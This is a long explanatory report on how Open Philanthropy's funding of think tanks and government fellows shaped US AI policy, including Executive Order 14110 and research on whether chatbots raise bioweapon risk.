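While Jason Matheny was in the White House, between March 2021 and June 2022, he brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed the CyberAI project at CSET, to work on AI policy under the Act. According to documents the Washington Examiner published in April 2026, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government repaid the university at the end of each month.

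Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's government work, and Georgetown in effect handled his payroll. Open Philanthropy neither employed him nor funded that work, so the claim that a donor paid for a White House adviser is wrong in his case. Section 208 still treated Georgetown's financial interests as his own.

Critics can still make the narrower complaint that even donors who never pay for government work can affect who is available and well known when an official needs an expert. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, where Buchanan worked before he entered government, and the official who recruited him had founded the centre with the foundation's money. The Examiner itself cautioned that these ties do not show that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

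The Examiner also pointed out that Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep such limits. The letter came years after Buchanan started work, so it is poor evidence that he was acting on the company's wishes. Buchanan replied that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts.

His documents do not settle the question for Horizon's fellows in federal agencies. Horizon paid those fellows, so the donor's money funded their government work much more directly. Whether an agency repaid any of it would depend on each fellow's agreement.

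### Fellows in Congress

The Washington Examiner wrote that the Act also lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress. The statute does not support this. Its definition of a federal agency covers executive agencies, military departments, courts and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office or a committee is not much like any of these. Outside groups can pay congressional fellows, but under House and Senate rules rather than the Act.

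The Senate generally bans private subsidies for official work. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* allows fellowships that are mainly for the fellow's education, and leaves the supervising senator to decide whether a programme qualifies. A fellow whose pay comes mainly from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. Fellows must also avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

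Read literally, this guidance is awkward for Horizon. Its first class depended on Open Philanthropy, and some of its Senate fellows worked on AI, which was both a cause and an investment for Moskovitz. But the guidance includes figures for 2025 and may be stricter than the text in force when the fellows arrived. The Project On Government Oversight's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* quotes an earlier version that referred to the "individual company or industry" providing the money, which would not obviously cover a wealthy couple's foundation. It is also unclear whether "interest" includes a charitable cause or only a financial stake.

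The House Ethics Committee expects a fellowship's sponsor to be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Under House rules, members should not give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, or let the arrangement give special interests an undue advantage. Horizon sold nothing to the government and had no obvious financial stake in a fellow's work on AI, so a conflict would have to come from its donors' interests.

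### What an outsider could find out

A Senate fellow's supervisor had to file a public report giving the source and amount of the fellow's pay when the fellow started, every quarter and at the end. The host senator would therefore almost certainly have known who was paying. But the report only had to name the organization that paid the fellow, not that organization's funders. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* describes how one group's fellows correctly listed the group as their source of pay, although its sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. A report that named Horizon but not Open Philanthropy would also have been complete.

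Fellows also had to disclose their own finances if their earnings reached a threshold, which was $132,552 in 2021 (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021) and has since risen. Most Horizon fellows earned less.

Senate offices often ignored the Senate's reporting rules. POGO found that about 14% of 442 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018 did not name the source of pay. The Senate kept the reports on paper in a single office, where people had to go in person to read them. The House collected no such reports, so the public had to rely on what the fellow, the office or the sponsor chose to publish.

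Horizon's fellows were easier to trace than these rules required, because Horizon and Open Philanthropy published so much themselves. A senator could have connected Horizon to Open Philanthropy in a few minutes, but nothing on the Senate's form would have prompted anyone to look.

House rules require hearing witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. They must also disclose whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in it. The rule does not cover grants from American foundations, so it did not require Matheny and Dewey Murdick to mention Open Philanthropy's support for RAND and CSET when they testified to the House science committee in June 2023. The Senate has no equivalent chamber-wide rule, though its committees can ask witnesses about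 their funding.

A think tank has no general legal duty to name donors in its reports. Under US tax law, most charities may keep donors' names out of the public copies of their tax returns, but private foundations must list the grants they make. A reader of a RAND or CSET paper could therefore trace Good Ventures' money more reliably through Good Ventures' own filings than through the recipient's. Tracing is harder for gifts made through intermediaries such as Vanguard Charitable, one of Horizon's larger funders.

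### Other fellowships

Horizon used an established model. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government since 1973. Its more than 30 partner organisations choose and pay their own fellows. Some fellows wrote "AAAS" on their Senate forms when another organisation was paying them, which hid the real sponsor. POGO checked 230 Senate placements in the AAAS directory from 2008 to 2018 and found that only 42% of the fellows had filed at least one of the required forms.

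Several older schemes involved more direct conflicts of interest than anything reported about Horizon. The American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee on a bill it endorsed. UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, paid $168,000 a year to a fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office. Alexander chaired the subcommittee that set the laboratory's budget and led a push to exempt the national laboratories from new oversight of their computer spending. POGO did not show that the fellow worked on the exemption, but his employer stood to gain from it.

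TechCongress, which has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, is more similar to Horizon because it also raises money from foundations and then supports the fellows itself. A Senate form naming only TechCongress would have left out those foundations in the same way.

The nearest parallel in the executive branch is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Cruz's letter cites Politico's 2022 reports that Schmidt had used the Act to fund posts for associates in the White House science office and had helped pay for dozens of jobs across the Biden administration. So people were already arguing about a technology billionaire's role in AI policy and use of the Act more than a year before Politico wrote about Horizon. Schmidt had run a company with a large commercial interest in AI, whereas Moskovitz was an outside investor in one. Both cases raise the question of whether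 a rich person with a stake in an industry should help staff the offices that might regulate it.

### Stretton's objection and the case for fellowships

Tim Stretton, the POGO official, thought it improper for Horizon's fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. The Senate's ban on apparent conflicts helps his case, because he needs to show only that a reasonable person would wonder whether a fellow had done the funder a favour, not that one had.

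He was not objecting to outside pay itself, because POGO sponsors congressional fellows too. In 2018 it had two, one working for a Republican and one for a Democrat. To guard against the problem he described, POGO published each fellow's stipend and host office, made fellows promise not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and limited its contact with them to employment matters such as pay.

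The difficulty is deciding how broadly to define a funder's interest. If it includes any subject the funder cares about, an AI specialist paid by a donor worried about AI could not work on AI, and a nuclear engineer sponsored by a nuclear society could not work on nuclear power. The office would lose the expertise it wanted from the fellow. If it includes only the sponsor's own finances, Horizon's fellows would easily comply, but so would the fellows of almost any billionaire who gave through a nonprofit. A compromise would bar fellows from decisions that affect companies in which a major donor has invested. That would have kept some Horizon fellows from working on rules aimed at Anthropic and its few rivals, but still let them work on subjects such as DNA screening.

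One argument for such schemes is the shortage of staff. POGO cites a Brookings count that House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, while most states' populations grew. Fellows give these offices expertise they could not otherwise afford. Agency officials told GAO that borrowing people was quicker than hiring them and brought in specialists who would not leave a university post permanently. The Pentagon's research agency borrowed a manager for its AI programmes, and its officials credited one of the resulting projects with major advances in voice recognition.

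Some fellows stay on in government, which supporters count as a success. One Horizon fellow at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security studied whether export controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology, and later received an offer to keep working in government. But OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people borrowed under the Act, and not to use the Act to help people change careers. The offer would have gone against that advice if the fellow was borrowed under the Act and the bureau offered him a permanent job.

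Free staff also bring a bias that disclosure cannot remove, because offices get extra help on the subjects donors will pay for. In 2023, Open Philanthropy was willing to fund a lot of help on AI and biosecurity. POGO's main proposals for Congress were that the House adopt the Senate's reporting rules and that both chambers put the forms online. Those changes would have made Horizon's name easier to find, but readers would still have had to look up Horizon's funders to find Open Philanthropy.

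## Does taking a funder's money make an expert its proxy?

A funded expert can be wrong or biased without being anyone's proxy. The proxy charge is narrower than a complaint about bias, and it holds only if five things are true together:

1. The funder has a policy goal.
2. The funder pays the expert.
3. The expert promotes that goal.
4. The payment explains why the expert promotes it.
5. The officials and readers who hear the expert do not know about the payment.

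The reporting supports the first premise well, since Open Philanthropy published its reasons for many of these grants and Luke Muehlhauser's 2023 list of policy ideas was also public. The second premise is true of institutions but harder to show for individuals. Open Philanthropy gave money to RAND, and Matheny decided how to spend it, but the coverage does not trace any gift to Jeff Alstott's salary. The third premise clearly holds for both men, because they told Congress publicly what they wanted the government to do. The coverage cites no memo or amendment showing that it holds for the Horizon fellows in Senate offices.

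The evidence on the fifth premise is mixed, because Open Philanthropy published its grants but experts generally did not have to mention them. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), written testimony to the Senate, describes RAND as nonprofit and nonpartisan. According to a footnote, RAND discloses who funds its published research, but the testimony "is not a research publication". The document does not name Open Philanthropy.

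Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which could mean either that the money changed what the expert believes or says, or that it helped someone who already believed it to get a hearing. Only the first would make the expert a proxy. In the second case the donor has gained influence, which may be a good reason to worry, but the expert is still giving an honest opinion.

### Control, selection, dependence and shared community

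A funder controls an expert if it tells the expert what to say. Written instructions would show this, and so would a grant agreement that let Open Philanthropy veto conclusions. The coverage cites neither, and the documents the Washington Examiner obtained about Ben Buchanan concern his job and pay. But freedom-of-information law covers federal agencies, not RAND or a private foundation, so reporters could not use it to get their correspondence with each other.

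A funder can also get the advice it wants by selecting people who already agree with it. The best evidence of this would be opinions an expert held before the funding, and Matheny's are easy to document. He published *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in Risk Analysis in 2007, before Open Philanthropy existed. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) quotes him telling lawmakers that April that large models could help develop "very capable biological weapons". But Open Philanthropy dates its first 2023 gift to RAND to the same month, so the 2007 article is better evidence. Alstott's work at IARPA had already covered both AI and biosecurity.

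Political scientists have described something similar in lobbying. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly give information and labour to legislators who already agree with them, so that those legislators can do more, rather than trying to change legislators' minds.

A funder's choice of whom to support can distort advice even when every adviser is honest and the money changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 30 out of 100 specialists think a danger is urgent and 70 do not. If one donor pays for 20 of the 30 to work in Washington, and other funders pay for 5 of the 70, then four out of five specialists an official meets there will call the danger urgent. The official will overestimate how many specialists hold that view. The press coverage doesn't include real figures for AI biorisk.

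The influence of future grants is harder to detect, because a researcher who fears losing money may just avoid a subject. Signs of it would include conclusions that softened after a grant, or grantees who stopped criticising the funder. The coverage reports no such case, though some grantees were exposed to the pressure. According to the Examiner, CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy when Buchanan entered government. RAND as a whole relied much less on the foundation, but Sella Nevo told VentureBeat that his Meselson Center was RAND's youngest centre and one of its smallest, with a handful of researchers. A centre like that would struggle if it lost a major donor. But Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CSET after Matheny left, despite its earlier warning.

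Some of the agreement would probably remain without the money, because many of these people belonged to the same community. VentureBeat's evidence about the RAND authors mostly consists of such ties. In a letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz also named Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND whom he called an effective altruism advocate and who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Agreement among members of a community is weaker evidence, though membership does not make someone the community's agent. A list of grants would not reveal these ties.

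### Alstott's six recommendations

One easily tested claim in Cruz's letter is that Executive Order 14110 "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in a senior RAND official's testimony. The official was Alstott, who testified before a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists him as a witness alongside Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. At least two of the three witnesses therefore worked for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded.

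Alstott told the senators that existing AI models could help non-state groups plan and carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. He then made six recommendations, and President Biden signed the order 41 days later. The table compares the recommendations with section 4 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Match |
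|---|---|---|
| 1. Make owners of large computing clusters, such as those with over 10,000 advanced chips, report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Made owners report clusters' location and computing power; told the Commerce Department to propose rules on identifying foreign cloud customers and reporting their large training runs | Partial: no security standard for clusters and no checks on American customers |
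| 2. Make developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations protect them from theft and leaks | Made developers above the same threshold tell the government how they protect their models | Partial: a duty to report, with no minimum standard |
| 3. Make these models undergo independent assessment before training, during it and before release, and possibly hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report the results of safety tests; told agencies to write testing guidelines and build testing tools | Weak: no compulsory independent assessment and no power to hold a model back |
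| 4. Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing equivalent | None |
| 5. Make suppliers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | Told the White House science office to write a screening framework that includes customer checks; told agencies to make the researchers they fund buy from suppliers that follow it | Partial: no duty where agencies do not fund the research |
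| 6. Make suppliers screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | Covered sequence screening in the same framework; told the Department of Homeland Security to plan stress tests of the screening | Partial: the same gap, and no length specified |

The order addressed the subjects of five recommendations but adopted none in full. Cruz was wrong about the safe harbour and overstated his case on independent assessment. The closest provision to the safe harbour is section 8, which set up a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI in healthcare.

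The order also set its reporting threshold for clusters higher than Alstott's example, at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Nvidia's leading chip in 2023 could do about 10<sup>15</sup> in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach it, ten times as many as in that example.

These gaps do not show that the White House rejected Alstott's stronger proposals, because a president can use only the powers he already has. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to demand reports from companies, and on emergency economic powers for the cloud rules. Requiring assessment before release would probably have needed a new law.

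The most distinctive match is the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Matheny had given to the House science committee in June, four months before the order. A shared number is better evidence of influence than a shared topic, because many people can worry about stolen models without choosing the same cut-off. But this one is a round number a little above the largest models of the time, so two groups could have chosen it independently.

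The order's biology provisions went beyond Alstott's list. It set a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also directed the Defense Department to commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, and Homeland Security to evaluate whether people could misuse AI to make biological and other weapons. Those provisions may have come from RAND's unpublished drafts or from someone else.

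### What a match would prove

Even a perfect match would be evidence of RAND's influence only if the order would otherwise have looked different. Most of Alstott's ideas were already in circulation:

- On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for a new agency to license and audit powerful models, as Fortune (2025) later recalled. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency.
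- Later that month, Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that run them. It also wanted advance notice of large training runs, tests by outside experts and checks on customers, and suggested that data centres report very large uses of computing power to a regulator.
- In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told senators that AI could make biological weapons easier to produce, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Fox News reported that he wanted companies to keep powerful models from the public until they passed tests.
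- The same month, seven companies made voluntary promises, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), to test models for biological risks, protect unreleased model weights and share safety information. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced more signatories a week before Alstott testified.

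DNA screening was even older, as the health department had published voluntary screening guidance for gene synthesis companies in 2010. The order directed officials to draw on existing government guidance.

The White House had also started on the order before Alstott spoke. The administration was "currently developing an executive order", according to a July fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). If RAND was already sending the White House text, Alstott may have been telling the Senate about ideas that officials were discussing with his colleagues. The evidence of RAND's involvement does not depend on the comparison, because a RAND spokesperson acknowledged that it had made recommendations.

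Some of these earlier proposals were not independent of Open Philanthropy either, since the foundation had given money to OpenAI and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Four of Alstott's six recommendations roughly match items on Muehlhauser's list from April 2023. He suggested licences for large clusters, security requirements for the most advanced models, safety tests that included independent auditors, and a narrow antitrust safe harbour for companies to cooperate on safety. Alstott's other two recommendations concern gene synthesis, which was outside the list's subject.

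The funder's list therefore matches the testimony more closely than the order does, and critics could have made more of it. But the match does not show why the two are similar. Alstott could have adopted the foundation's ideas because of its money, the foundation could have supported RAND because people there already held those ideas, or both could have picked them up from the same small group of AI policy specialists. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what Alstott thought before he came to RAND and whether people at RAND had helped shape Muehlhauser's list.

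### What research on sponsorship can add

The best evidence that funding affects findings comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for the research network Cochrane, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with those funded by others. The manufacturers' studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often, and standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. A company can get a favourable result without faking anything, for example by testing its drug against a weak alternative.

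That figure cannot be applied directly to think tanks. A drug company profits from a particular result and often helps design the study, while Open Philanthropy had no product to sell and left the choice of studies to Matheny. Researchers can also compare a drug trial with other trials of the same drug, but they have no similar benchmark for a recommendation about AI clusters.

In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied a closer case, think tanks that analyse nuclear weapons policy. They interviewed people who had worked in the field and reported that funding could lead analysts to censor themselves and institutions to filter out unwelcome perspectives. Many of the funders that concerned them, such as arms manufacturers, had a direct stake in nuclear weapons. But self-censorship does not require a commercial sponsor. An analyst who doubts that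 chatbots make bioweapons easier to build might keep quiet if the centre's main donor is convinced that they do.

A foundation's incentives are better than a drug company's in that the company can profit when a study wrongly finds that its drug works, whereas a foundation that wants to prevent pandemics wastes money if it prepares for the wrong danger. But readers know to discount a company's praise for its own drug and may not think to discount a foundation's sincere belief. Foundation staff also have careers and budgets that depend on their cause continuing to look important.

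### Did the donors stand to profit?

Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic makes his case somewhat more like the drug company's. The Examiner reports that the stake had grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. In his 2024 letters, Cruz accused AI companies of "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration. In his letter to RAND, he argued that the order would protect established companies, and cited Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust as if it were current, though Matheny had given it up nine months earlier.

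The accusation works only if the rules would benefit Anthropic. Deborah Raji's worry that licensing would entrench the leading companies has a reasonable basis in economics. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Many compliance costs are fixed, so a large company can spread them over far more revenue than a small one. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for licensing, GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* noted that licensing could shield established companies from competition, and that Microsoft already had nearly 350 employees specialising in governance. Privacy law offers some evidence of the effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that after the European Union's data protection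 law took effect, websites used fewer outside technology vendors and the vendor market became more concentrated.

Mike Levine replied for Open Philanthropy that rules on the most powerful models would spare small companies, but that depends on a high threshold. Alstott described 10<sup>26</sup> operations as several times more than developers had used for any existing model. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security wrote that the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments included most of those able to build frontier models (CNAS, 2023). According to GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023), Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few largest developers, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Even a $1 million reporting bill would add only 1% to the cost of training a $100 million model. Section 5 of the order also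 directed agencies to promote competition in AI and to address the risk of a few firms controlling key inputs.

The capture argument is stronger against Alstott's testimony than against the order that Cruz was attacking. The order's reporting duties were light and applied to the largest developers, so it is hard to see how they would have protected Anthropic from a start-up. Licensing could protect established companies, because a regulator could delay a challenger's model while they went on selling theirs, and a fixed threshold would catch smaller companies as computing became cheaper. Alstott's third recommendation, under which the government might hold models back, carried that risk, and section 4 did not adopt it.

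Two of the six recommendations, those on gene synthesis, help test motive because they would have put costs on DNA suppliers and earned Anthropic nothing. Fear of a pandemic explains all six recommendations, while a wish to protect AI companies explains at most four. An AI company might gain if somebody else had to prevent attacks, but this would be a roundabout way to make money. Moskovitz's concern about AI could also explain both his investment in a company that emphasised safety and his grants to people who wanted rules. The conflict of interest remains even if these explanations are right.

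The companies' enthusiasm for licensing did not last. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in his replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. When Altman returned to the Senate that May, Fortune described his testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier request for a licensing agency. He may never have expected OpenAI to profit from licensing, or he may have stopped asking for something Washington no longer wanted to provide.

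## Was the research on AI and biological weapons skewed by its funding?

The best-known studies behind the 2023 warnings were weak, and most came from people or organisations that Open Philanthropy had supported. It is much less clear that the funding made them weak. RAND, one of the largest grantees, soon ran a better study and found no measurable danger from the chatbots of the day. Since then, results have depended more on what researchers tested than on who funded them.

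### The citation trail

In early November 2023, a few days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) published the sharpest criticism of this research, *Propaganda or Science*, on the forum LessWrong. It started from a policy paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. The paper argued that some highly capable future models would be too dangerous to release openly, and biological weapons were one of its main reasons. 1a3orn looked up the sources it cited on biological weapons.

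1a3orn thought good evidence would have to show both that a chatbot gives people information they could not easily find on the web or in a textbook, and that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb, for example, is getting refined uranium, so governments control the uranium rather than physics textbooks. If knowledge is only a tiny part of the difficulty of making biological weapons, a chatbot that supplies all of it barely changes the danger.

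The sources were weak by these standards. Some only described what AI could do in chemistry. Others were statements by AI companies, and 1a3orn thought Anthropic's were the best evidence of all. Anthropic said biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and the extra help to an attacker was probably "small today, but growing relatively fast". It did not publish the data, so outsiders couldn't tell how small the effect was, or whether the experts had spent as long looking for the same information online.

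That left two scientific sources. One was an overview by the researcher Jonas Sandbrink, who called the risks "still largely speculative" and left open whether chatbots taught people about dangerous biology any better than search engines did. The other was an hour-long classroom experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Sandbrink cited it too, as did the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and a statement from a biosecurity meeting that a group called Helena convened. An official who read all four documents would have seen several bodies apparently agreeing, though the MIT experiment was the only one behind them.

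### The classroom and the hackathon

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described that hour in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Instructors put people without scientific training into three groups of three or four and asked them to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. People with graduate training in science did not take part. Each group then reported what it had learned, and the researchers based their paper on these reports.

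No group worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots helped beyond ordinary web search. The students could also search the web on their own devices during the hour, which made the chatbots' contribution even harder to determine. They had heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics beforehand, so they knew roughly what to ask.

The researchers acknowledged these limits. In their methods section they called the work a classroom exercise, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", and they wrote that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic. But their abstract said the results suggested that chatbots would make pandemic agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified", and they recommended outside testing of new models, removal of some virology papers from training data and universal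 DNA screening.

Others left out more of the paper's caution when they cited it. The Center for AI Safety used it to support a claim that chatbots could provide "step-by-step instructions" for making pathogens, but according to Soice and colleagues, the students had not had time to ask for a walk-through.

While 1a3orn was writing, a second paper from the same group appeared, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The researchers organised a hackathon in which people with college to graduate-level knowledge of biology tried to learn how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, making their bad intentions obvious in their prompts. They used two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. One still had its safeguards, and the researchers had altered the other so that it would not refuse.

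The participants found some but not all of the necessary information. The researchers had compiled their checklist of that information from public sources, so a skilled person could already find everything on it. Again, no group used only the web. 1a3orn also objected to a later revision of the paper. Critics had complained that the altered model had received extra training on virology papers, and in the revision the researchers stated that this training had made no difference, without reporting a comparison that would show it.

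### What the grants can explain

1a3orn then added up Open Philanthropy's grants. By late 2023, Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the classroom paper's authors worked, half a million dollars to Helena, and $77,000 to Sandbrink. It had also given at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

According to the essay, Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and paid for studies that happened to lack a control group, which policy writers then oversold. Or it might have wanted something scientific enough to footnote in a paper calling for a ban. 1a3orn acknowledged that the truth could be somewhere in between, but accused the foundation of funding research that was "always going to give the same result no matter the state of the world".

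The part of that accusation about the research is well supported, because an exercise with no comparison group could hardly have led to the conclusion that chatbots add nothing. There is less evidence for the claim about the funder. The money went to organisations and to one individual author, and 1a3orn did not trace any of it to a particular study. A one-hour class exercise is also unlikely to have needed a grant.

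Open Philanthropy also funded so much private biosecurity work that good and bad papers alike would have its money behind them. To show that this money lowered the quality, someone would have to compare its grantees' papers with similar ones by people it did not fund, and 1a3orn had no such comparison. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the classroom study, had a more direct interest in one of the paper's recommendations, DNA screening, because he also listed an affiliation with the SecureDNA Foundation, which develops such screening.

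### Replies from the researchers

A co-author of the hackathon paper replied below the essay. She agreed that including a group that used only Google would have "substantially increased the methodological rigor" of the work. The team had discussed this beforehand and decided against it, but she did not say why. She also accepted that without such a group, the paper did not show that existing open models made bioterrorism by non-experts more likely.

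She still defended the main claim, which was about future models. She argued that a chatbot is useful as a cheap expert tutor even if every fact it gives is already public. When she started in a synthetic biology laboratory, she mostly needed answers to practical questions. A senior student could answer them, and a chatbot probably could now. She asked sceptics whether they would bet that chatbots would have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. If not, she said, they needed to explain why weapons research would be different.

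1a3orn replied that the questions she described were innocent and that any company's closed chatbot would answer them too, so restricting open models would achieve little. That is a good objection to the policy, but it doesn't refute her point about tutoring. Her argument, however, came from her experience of laboratories and the general usefulness of chatbots, and the hackathon added almost nothing to it. She partly conceded this too, writing that the team could perhaps have made its case without the experiment, but that the point would have been less clear to policymakers.

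A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded him, agreed that none of the papers showed a present danger. He added that people in the field often rely on evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants laws passed based on secret information must be above reproach in their reasoning and their funding. Secrecy does make the funding more important, because readers who cannot check the evidence have to judge the person presenting it.

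Other readers thought 1a3orn had been unfair to the original policy paper, which said in a footnote that it made no claim about the danger of existing models. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between present and future models, but pointed out that the paper also called it prudent to assume that the next generation might pose extreme risks. One of the paper's authors accepted that the criticism of the biology sources was valid.

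Someone who had worked at another Open Philanthropy grantee for 18 months could recall the foundation suggesting only one project. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the wide discretion Jason Matheny had over the gifts to RAND.

The strongest objection to 1a3orn's harsher explanation came from a commenter who cited research with the same funder and the opposite conclusion. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thanked Open Philanthropy for its grants and argued that lone amateurs were never a serious source of global catastrophe. In his view, the hardest part of creating a new biological threat is finding out whether it would spread in the real world, and AI does not help because the missing data can come only from slow, expensive testing. He thought that only a large, deliberate programme could manage this, and that such a programme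 could easily get around controls on buying DNA, so he wanted governments to focus on intelligence gathering instead.

Montague therefore rejected the reasoning behind much of what other grantees proposed, including Alstott's two recommendations on gene synthesis. He thanked Esvelt for "numerous stimulating and cordial disagreements". His argument covers only new agents that could spread across the world, and a smaller attack with a known agent could still kill many people. But the foundation paid for his work, which suggests it wanted more than alarming research to cite.

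The paper seems to have had few readers. 1a3orn mentioned an article in which a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that knowledge was not the main obstacle, and found no discussion of it on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the institute's website. That article was very probably this paper. Montague worked at the institute as well as at Johns Hopkins. If so, Open Philanthropy paid for both sides of the argument, and the policy writers mostly cited one. The bias would then have come from what people in the field chose to read and repeat, and could not be found by looking at a list of grants.

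### RAND's two reports

Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND were meanwhile running the kind of test that SecureBio had not run. They used red teams, groups of people who play the attacker to expose a weakness. In an interim report in October 2023, they wrote that chatbots had not produced explicit instructions for making a biological weapon but had offered guidance that could help someone plan an attack. Readers could quote either finding to support their case. The researchers did not yet say whether people using only the web had done any worse.

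The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, followed in January 2024 and made the comparison. In the main experiment, 12 teams of three people each worked on one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team used only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for an attack. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale for whether the biology and the operation would work.

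The scores with and without AI did not differ significantly. RAND concluded that using existing chatbots "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Only four teams used the internet without AI, so the experiment could have detected a large effect but would probably have missed a modest one. It also tested written plans, which nobody had to carry out in a laboratory.

Even so, this study could have come out either way, which 1a3orn had said was not true of the earlier work. RAND published a result that weakened the case for urgency, even though it had taken Open Philanthropy's money and given the White House proposals on AI and biology. The October report shows that the experiment was under way before Politico's December article, which counts against any suspicion that RAND was trying to look independent in response.

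The result counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy's money decided RAND's findings. It is weaker evidence on whether the money affected which questions RAND studied, or what its staff told officials before the findings were in. In September 2023, RAND's Alstott warned the Senate that existing models could help attackers. Four months later, after Biden had signed the order, RAND reported that it could not detect any such help with planning.

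OpenAI published a similar trial in the same month, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find its product harmless, yet its estimate was slightly more worrying than RAND's.

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

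In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Aidan Peppin, Anka Reuel and colleagues judged that most of the research was at an early stage, speculative or poorly documented. The available studies suggested no immediate risk from existing language models or biological design tools, but the reviewers wanted much more rigorous work on future ones. Their academic paper reached a conclusion close to the one 1a3orn had reached a year earlier. Several of them, too, had a stake in the question, because they worked for Cohere, a company that sells language models.

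Less reassuring evidence soon followed. In April 2025, SecureBio and its partners released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and expert virologists about 22%, although the experts answered questions in their specialities and could search the web. The model outscored 94% of them. However, a test of this kind measures a model's knowledge but not what a beginner could do with it.

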